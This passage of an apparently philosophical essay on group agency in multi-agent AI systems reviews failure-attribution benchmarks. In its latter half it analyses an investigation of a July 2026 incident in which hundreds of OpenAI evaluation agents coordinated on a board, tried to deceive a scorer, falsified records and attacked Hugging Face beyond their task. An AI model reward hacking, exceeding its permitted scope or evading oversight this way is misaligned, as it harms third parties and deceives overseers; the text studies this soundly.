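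An advantage of the proposal is that a claim of emergence can now fail, but the amount of synergy depends partly on convention. Suppose a machine runs only when two operators both press a button, and each presses it half the time, independently of the other. Together, the operators' choices provide 0.811 bits of information about whether the machine runs, and each choice alone provides 0.311. A common convention sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. The redundancy is then 0.311 bits, neither operator provides any unique information, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Under another convention, which Riedl and Rosas work through for the same relation, the synergy is 0.311 bits. We can't determine which convention is right by examining the machine. The practical criterion avoids this choice because it uses only mutual information.

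Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not settle what to count as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look, and they ask researchers to report these choices and try alternatives. They also say that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, which is why the tests on groups of ten used pairs and triples. They concede to skeptics that behavior one can describe only by taking several parts together need not come from a mechanism that involves several parts at once.

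Their notion of synergy is also very broad. If an AI system's question prompts a person to recall something she already knew but could not have produced alone, they count the result as synergy by definition. They report that another team found synergy inside single language models, mostly in the middle layers, and that disabling the components with the most synergy did the most harm to performance on complex tasks. A realist about group agents may welcome a measure that applies both to a team and to each of its members, but for that reason we can't use it to determine which of them is the agent.

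### The same computing budget without interaction

Riedl did not claim that his groups outperformed a single agent, and on this task they almost certainly didn't. Ten guesses between 0 and 50 add up to at most 500, so a single agent guessing the total could always find the target within nine guesses. A group can therefore have a structure of its own and still be worse at the task than any of its members would be alone. Conversely, a majority vote among agents that never interact can beat a single agent.

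He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, asked when interaction itself makes a group more accurate. Groups usually write far more text than a single agent, and extra attempts alone raise the chance of a right answer. He and colleagues therefore measured how many tokens each group wrote and worked out how many independent agents the same number would pay for. They then compared the group with three standards:

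- a single agent;
- a majority vote among the independent agents;
- the chance that at least one of the independent agents is right.

The last of these is the hardest to beat. If each of n independent agents answers a question correctly with probability p, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four agents with p = 0.3, that is 76%. No method of choosing among the agents' answers can do better, because even a perfect judge can pick a right answer only if an agent has given one. A group that does better must have found answers through interaction that its members would not have found working alone.

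When every agent could see the whole question, interaction did not help. He and colleagues tested three existing methods (a debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that hands out subtasks) on six sets of problems. None did better than the majority vote at equal cost. They say this is because a message mostly repeats information the receiving agent already has.

The results were different when each agent had only part of the information. HiddenBench is a set of 65 decisions with three options each. The facts that all four agents share point to a wrong option. Each agent also has private facts, which point to the right option when combined. The table compares how often groups running a Qwen model chose correctly with how often at least one of the independent agents did, using the same resources.

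| How the four agents worked | Group correct | Cost in independent agents | At least one independent agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Debated for two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Organized their own reading | 68% | 21.3 | 80% |
| Passed on their private facts word for word | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

Sharing facts worked better than any possible method of choosing among independent answers, and it had the lowest cost in the table. The debaters did worse because they shared conclusions drawn from partial evidence, and those who read the conclusions adopted them without getting the facts they lacked.

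This is good evidence that interaction can matter a great deal, but each independent agent held only some of the facts. When He and colleagues gave the independent agents all the facts and the same budget, the agents were right 94% of the time. So the group's advantage over its isolated members came almost entirely from getting information to agents who could use it. The divided bank lacked this transfer of information. An individualist can fully describe the remedy by saying which agent received which fact and when.

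The groups that organized their own reading are more interesting for the realist, because nobody assigned them roles. Each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every private fact and became a hub. Letting the agents transfer their allowances raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. But the groups used about two-thirds of their tokens to negotiate and wait, and stayed well below the hardest standard. Of the six models He and colleagues tested, only the one in the table formed hubs regularly.

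The agents in these groups did divide the labor, and the division arose from their interactions. But the hub answered just as a single agent with all the facts would have, and the others deferred to it. Any agency the group had was therefore as redundant as that of a group with Hobbes's single representative.

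## Finding the agent responsible for a team's failure in a full log

When a team of agents fails at a task, its engineers want to know which agent to correct. If individualists are right about such teams, a full record of the members should at least help them find out. A log can have up to five layers, each of which helps with a different question:

| Layer | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
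| Messages and other inputs | What information did each agent have when it acted? |
| Actions and the results of using tools | Who did what, and in what order? |
| Written reasoning | What reason did the agent give? |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text | Does the stated reason match what happened inside the model? |
| State of the environment, such as files and account balances | What did each action change, and what could the other agents have found out? |

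A complete log contains the first three layers. Engineers can add the fourth only if they run the model themselves or its provider cooperates. To assign responsibility, engineers need to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and none of the layers records this.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying the agent responsible for a team's failure. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, each for a single question. The exception was Magentic-One, a team of five agents that engineers designed by hand. The questions came from two existing test sets and required work such as searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent 84 hours naming one responsible agent and one responsible step in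 each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

The benchmark defines responsibility by a counterfactual test. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

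Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. With GPT-4o, showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing the log one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

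### Better tools and fuller logs

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best results so far on the same logs. In their program, a language model works out which earlier steps each step drew on, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It identified the right agent in 72.3% of the logs and the right step in 52.7%. The comparison with the 2025 results is rough, because Zhang and colleagues gave short and long logs equal weight in their averages, while Deng and colleagues pooled all 184 logs.

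In one of these logs, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. At step 19, the team answered that the two rankings had five films in common, but the correct number was six. The program attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had. This case fully fits the individualist's view, because one agent had the right information and misread it.

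Newer models also do better without special methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time on the short logs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the long logs, 39%, although the test set was so small that a single log changed a score by more than three points.

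Zheng and colleagues also recorded the activations of smaller models reading the logs, and trained a simple classifier to identify the responsible step from those activations. With one Qwen model, the classifier was right on 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain information that is missing from their answers. But the classifier had the advantage of training on logs labeled by the experts, and it may have learned which kinds of step experts tend to blame. The activations also come from the model reading the log, so they provide no evidence about what happened inside the agents that failed.

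Part of the difficulty was that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had been shown. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably traced from its logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures that includes every agent's inputs and configuration, along with a copy of the system that can be rerun. Their method found the right step 17% of the time without the inputs and configuration, 30% with them, and 33% when it also reran the system from suspected steps.

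This suggests that many of the early failures came from weak tools and partial records, as an individualist would expect. The highest scores also support this. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 logs from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. When a known error has caused the failure, current tools usually find it. The lower scores on ordinary failures may mean that some of them have no such error, though the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and systems.

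### Experts who blame different steps

If every failure had one responsible step, experts with enough time should mostly agree on it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them marked, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another thinks it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that assuming a single root cause is a mistake.

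Their figures don't quite show this, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and a step with one mark may be a minor slip that the other two didn't think worth mentioning. Chen and colleagues' experts had to choose one step by a stated rule, and they agreed fairly well even before discussing their answers (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

But they followed a different rule from the one in Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Both errors pass Zhang and colleagues' test, so they blame the first agent because it erred earlier. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. A more detailed log would not settle which rule is right, since both apply to the same events and the choice between them depends on what one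 expects of a checker.

### How many failures are failures of coordination

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by kind rather than by the agent responsible. It identifies 14 kinds of failure from the logs of seven systems, in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Human annotators who applied these categories agreed closely (0.88 on a similar scale). A language model given the same task agreed with the humans at 0.77, which allowed the team to cover 1,642 logs.

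About 32% of the failures fell under misalignment between agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports an earlier breakdown that put the figure at about 37%. Neither figure measures how often no single agent was responsible. The largest category within the 32%, at 13.2% of all failures, covers cases where an agent's actions did not match its own reasoning, which is arguably that agent's fault. The other kinds of misalignment make up about 19% of failures, and some of those may also be one agent's fault, if it ignored what another plainly told it.

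*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. The runs failed more often because agents did not correct an error or reached a decision badly than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures arose only after the agents had seen one another's answers. An investigator who examined each agent alone would miss these failures, just as testing single agents missed the Llama 3 populations' bias toward M.

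### Two reasonable agents and an overspent budget

In this invented log, an organizer wants a room and lunch for 40 people for at most $1,000 in total. The two agents cannot see each other's prices or orders, and they cannot message each other.

| Step | Who acts | What it has received | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | The organizer's request | Sends the request to both agents and gives one the room and the other the lunch |
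| 2 | Room agent | The request; rooms at $450 and $600 | Books the $600 room, reasoning that $400 will pay for lunch |
| 3 | Lunch agent | The request; lunches at $350 and $500 | Orders the $500 lunch, reasoning that $500 will pay for a room |
| 4 | Software | Both bills | Adds them up to $1,100 and reports that the task has failed |

Both agents reasoned correctly. There was a lunch for less than $400 and a room for less than $500, but each agent treated the same $100 as its own to spend.

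Replacing either the $600 room with the $450 one or the $500 lunch with the $350 one lowers the total to $950, and the team succeeds. So the test identifies both agents as responsible. The rule in Who&When selects the room agent because it ordered first. If the software had called on the lunch agent first, the rule would have selected that agent for the same lunch order.

The test can also identify no culprit, because it applies only to mistakes, and neither agent made one given what it had been told. Even if we drop this requirement, there may be no culprit. Suppose the cheaper room had cost $550 and the cheaper lunch $450. Changing either order alone would then leave the total at $1,050, and only changing both would make the task succeed. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the room agent would still be responsible, because the definition allows later steps to be corrected as well,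 including the lunch order. Deng and colleagues instead ask how the run would continue from the corrected step. The lunch agent cannot see the room order, so it would order the same lunch and the team would fail again.

Blaming whoever wrote the software does not identify a responsible agent in the team. The software gave both agents the whole budget, and dividing the money between them would have prevented the failure, so the criticism is useful. It also suits the individualist, who can include the programmer in the explanation.

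Real teams also exceed shared limits. *Global Coherence* (Heng 2026) describes a planner, an executor and a verifier that could run 20 commands between them. No agent was in charge of the limit, and the team exceeded it in all five runs. It still exceeded the limit in four of five runs when the agents could see a running count. When the software refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit every time. Heng holds that no single command was a mistake. This is plausible when the agents could not see the count, but an agent that saw the count at 20 and ran another command looks responsible. Five runs per condition are too few to say how often teams exceed such a limit.

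### A failure with no culprit

The budget example resembles the company board's votes. At the original prices, each order made a difference to the failure, just as each yes vote made a difference to the three-to-two decision if the other votes are held fixed. At the second set of prices, neither order made a difference, just as no single vote did in the four-to-one decision. The combined total of the two orders, which was more than $1,000, made the difference.

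Individualists can therefore accept that some failures have no single responsible step. Even Watkins's rock-bottom explanations did not require any one individual to be at fault. Two agents drew on one budget, and neither could see how much the other had used. That explains the failure completely, and the engineer can see from it what to change. But the explanation cites a relation between the agents, so it counts against isolated individualism.

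It doesn't support realism about group agents, because it doesn't mention anything the team believed or wanted. Neither agent aimed to overspend, and overspending wasn't the team's aim either, because the team would have stayed within the limit if the lunch agent had seen the room bill. If anything, the failure is evidence that the team was not an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Like the divided bank, it had no procedure for combining what its members knew, so it had two estimates of what it could still spend.

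## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, explained from the agents' records

The two agents that overspent their budget could not communicate with each other. In July 2026, OpenAI tried to keep a far larger number of agents isolated from one another, but failed. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

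OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten this way, which was unintended. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

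The agents soon worked out how to get the answer to any task, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have just submitted their answers. Instead they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Many of the agents' runs ended abruptly early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

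### Records too long to read

The records give an individualist very good evidence about the members of a group. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and most of the others to a particular agent.

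But nobody could read all this. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would have needed more than 18 years. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and these analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators' own report was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

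Wijk and colleagues call the analysis agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent played down a deceptive act partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators worry that such reports made the agents' activities look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. If so, the reports overstate the evidence for treating the board as a single agent.

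The data also had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, because some broke off early and others lost stretches when an agent's computing environment restarted. Agents had also communicated outside the main board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it, usually to within minutes but occasionally with errors of hours. Some agents had falsified parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out others.

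Critics complain that OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. The most serious restriction for the dispute about group agents is that the investigators could not study how the agents had acquired their dispositions in training. They also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They used analysis agents to search every transcript for team structures, but ran out of time to read most of the results.

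### How the agents organized themselves

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. This second PHASEONE agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, starting at about 20% and falling to about 5% by July 11. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the second PHASEONE agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

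Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. This overstates the role of that agent, which issued a tenth of the assignments. The agent was also not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and it lost interest in the attack when its own idea for it failed.

The agents also developed rules. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone for the time being, and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D checked what a teammate had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then replaced the file. When B came back, it thanked D and agreed not to write to the file. The rules worked less well in another case, where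 an agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody did. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had signed a message.

Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, or agents that had already seen an answer improperly and so expected to fail. KAM1196A, which had seen an answer, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was against giving up its remaining budget, but decided to keep the promise. Agent 49903 had invented one of these experiments and watched others try it, but called off its own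 attempt because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit.

### Three explanations

Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes a dispute between people who see the episode as the beginning of a machine civilization and people who see an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and an irresponsible test. The second account explains what made the attack possible. It does not explain why hundreds of agents took the opportunity. One can explain that in at least three ways:

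| Explanation | What it cites | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Each agent's beliefs and aims, such as an impossible task and a wish to help peers | Agents with solvable tasks mostly stay out, as do agents that know nobody will check their records |
| Common training | Dispositions that the agents share because they run on the same model | Copies that have never met make the same moves, and differently trained models cooperate less |
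| A group goal | The board's aim of getting past the scorer | When an agent disappears or one approach fails, other agents or approaches take its place |

### What the agents gave as their reasons

Analysis agents examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour and tagged every reason those agents had written down. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Eighty-nine were looking for a solution to their task or for records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these tags carefully. If the tags are roughly right, most agents joined without being told to, and most thought they had something to gain.

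Explaining the attack by the agents' reasons works best where they behaved differently. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked the board for consent. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the second agent dropped the idea. Neither the agents' common training nor a goal of the board's would explain which agent had which scruples.

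The majority that joined gave fairly weak reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped only to find something interesting. Some took a role in the attack with little deliberation. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". These agents seem to have acted more from a readiness to join in than from calculation.

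The prediction about who stays out is also untested. The investigators chose transcripts of agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never appear in the data, and nobody has compared the agents that joined with similar ones that never found the board. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, the board altered the reasoning of some agents and made them more likely to take risks. That is plausible, but measuring the board's effect would require such a comparison.

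### Thoughts about "the collective"

Many agents wrote about "the collective", "the team" or "the board". When KAM1196A first agreed to its experiment, it reasoned, "We should obey collective." Such sentences express one agent's thoughts about a group, and are not evidence of a group mind. Weber's individualism has always allowed for thoughts like these, including an official's belief in the state. KAM1196A's belief that there was a collective it should obey helps explain its decision, even if the collective had no beliefs.

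The word "we" is even weaker evidence. One agent with a very large budget considered ending its run early for an experiment, and wrote that doing so would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance". Here "our" can only mean the agent's own, because the agent was contrasting it with the team's.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests how thoughts about the collective could have spread. An agent that sees itself as a member of a swarm writes messages that encourage others to see themselves the same way, and as more agents do so, these messages come to dominate the board. This is the kind of explanation an interactive individualist gives, much like the explanation of how a name spread through the Llama populations. The essay adds that one could think of the swarm as a party to a coalition with the parts of each model that identify with it. But the feedback loop can be explained without this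 addition, because it runs entirely from one agent's message to the next agent's view of itself.

### Seven hundred agents with much the same training

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one research model, which OpenAI called highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it keeps agents isolated in most of its training and testing, but in some cases a model may delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. According to Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report found that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) as a common problem in training, and warns that persistence can make misaligned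 behavior worse.

Several things in the records fit this explanation well. Other agents had started a board about five hours before the main one, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours of each other. Agents also understood messages that look far too terse to make sense of. Wijk and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the agents running on the same or similar models and working on similar tasks.

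Common training is therefore a serious alternative to group attitudes as an explanation of the attack. When hundreds of people who have never met do the same unusual thing, we look for an agreement or a shared cause. With copies of one model, we already know of a shared cause, their training. If most of them are disposed to look for a way to cheat when a task is impossible, and to help other agents they come across, then many will join an attack that seems to offer a chance to do both, and we don't need to suppose that the group wanted anything.

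But the agents had the same dispositions on July 10, when few of them were attacking Hugging Face. Participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% the next day, after one agent had made a breakthrough and another had reproduced it and posted the result. Training can explain why the agents responded to these messages as they did, but we need the messages themselves to explain why so many joined that morning. Training also can't explain why one copy became a coordinator and another its volunteer. For that we need to know what budget each had, when it arrived and what it had read. Even the mailboxes spread partly by imitation, since at least one later agent saw another's mailbox and deliberately copied it.

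The investigators could not test whether differently trained models would have cooperated less. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack, but both models came from OpenAI, so we can infer little from this about agents trained quite differently.

The agents' common training helps to explain why so many of them had the same reasons, as an upbringing helps to explain a person's motives. Explaining what they did by their training is therefore also compatible with explaining it by their reasons.

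### The board as something with a goal

Wijk and colleagues themselves write that "the board" achieved things, experimented and believed things about the scorer. The most natural goal to ascribe to it is finding a general way to get past the scorer. That goal would explain why agents pursued three broad approaches at once. It would also explain how they responded when a volunteer tried a dangerous experiment and never reported back. Others told everyone not to repeat it, and later agents set up automatic monitoring to study the same problem. Projects continued after the agents that started them had ended their runs, as when PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. D's replacement of B's file also fits. In these cases something went wrong or an agent left, and others kept working toward the same result. A realist about group agents should look for that kind of persistence. Neither Schelling's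 board nor the populations that settled on M showed it in a form that called for ascribing a goal.

The individualist can reply that the members already had the goal. In Riedl's number game, the instructions told each agent to help the group reach the target. Here the instructions forbade what the agents were doing, but agents with impossible tasks had usually begun looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. If the members of a group all want the same thing and find that they can get it more easily by working together, the group will be persistent even if it has no goal of its own.

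The volunteers are harder for the individualist to explain, because some worked toward a result that could no longer benefit them. But they wrote down their reasons. They thought they would fail anyway, had made a promise, or wanted to help their peers. Knowing the group's goal would not have let us predict that 49903 would back out of an experiment it had proposed.

It is also hard to find a point at which the board decided to attack Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 noticed on July 9 that a dataset there might be useful and asked for help reaching it. Other agents started working on this, agent 38148c made the first two breakthroughs on July 10 and 11, and hundreds more followed once they heard. Nobody put the attack to the board as a whole, and there was no procedure for doing so. The small teams that used HOLD and VETO came closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group agent, because their members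 accepted a way of deciding what the team would do and mostly kept to it. Those teams are probably better candidates for group agents than the board is.

The best way to test whether a goal belongs to the board rather than to its members would be to replace the members. The analysis identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all of their runs had ended by early on July 12. Activity fell sharply, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the drop shows little. A new coordinator was at work by July 13. Later, another set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages as the earlier agents had. The investigation did not cover that period, so it did not establish whether they also took up the earlier agents' aim.

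### Whether the investigators could have done without the group

Much of the investigators' talk about the board was a convenience, because there were too many records to tell the story agent by agent. Instead, they had a model sort messages into lines of work and plotted how busy each one was. One drawback was that they could mistake an individual for part of a group project. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase in one of the large collective projects. They learned from more complete transcripts that it was what an agent called itself. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which by OpenAI's later count covered the agents that wrote roughly 30% of the messages. They could say who had assigned what to whom only when they had transcripts for nearly all the agents that wrote messages. With better records of individuals, they thus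 replaced part of the group-level story with a more accurate one about particular agents.

Another example is the board's most consequential belief, that the scorer would read the agents' records. On a functionalist view, the case for attributing this belief to the board is stronger than the case for attributing knowledge to the divided bank, because the belief guided the division of labor and agents warned newcomers not to look at answers. But it is easy to restate the belief in terms of individual agents. Some had read the paper, drawn the wrong conclusion and told the others. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so an agent that passed could not come back and say so. This explains the error without a group mind. Realism about group agents is still possible, but it is redundant because it adds nothing to the explanation.

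Other parts of the account were needed to explain what happened. We can't understand why an agent would ruin its own chances in an experiment until we know who was waiting for the result. Some experiments yielded results only after the agent's run was over, so a lone agent could not have learned anything from them. Wijk and colleagues also think that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction and the agents never achieved their main aim in the period studied. Still, any adequate explanation has to include the assignments, the rules and the lines of work. Individualists can include these as relations between agents and rules that agents accept, but they can't explain the attack by reading the transcripts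 one at a time.

The group-level account was therefore partly indispensable, because the investigators could not explain what individual agents did without referring to the organization. Attributing beliefs and wishes to the board was only a convenience, which they used because nobody had time to work out which agents held them.

A holist could argue that the attack would have happened whichever agents had been on the board, so a list of who did what leaves out the property that mattered. The independent inventions and the number of agents working on the same problem support this. But 38148c made both of the first breakthroughs, and perhaps no other agent would have made them in time. The records can't settle the question. That would require rerunning the test many times, in a secure setting, with the same model but without 38148c's discoveries, and nobody can do this while the model remains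 deactivated.
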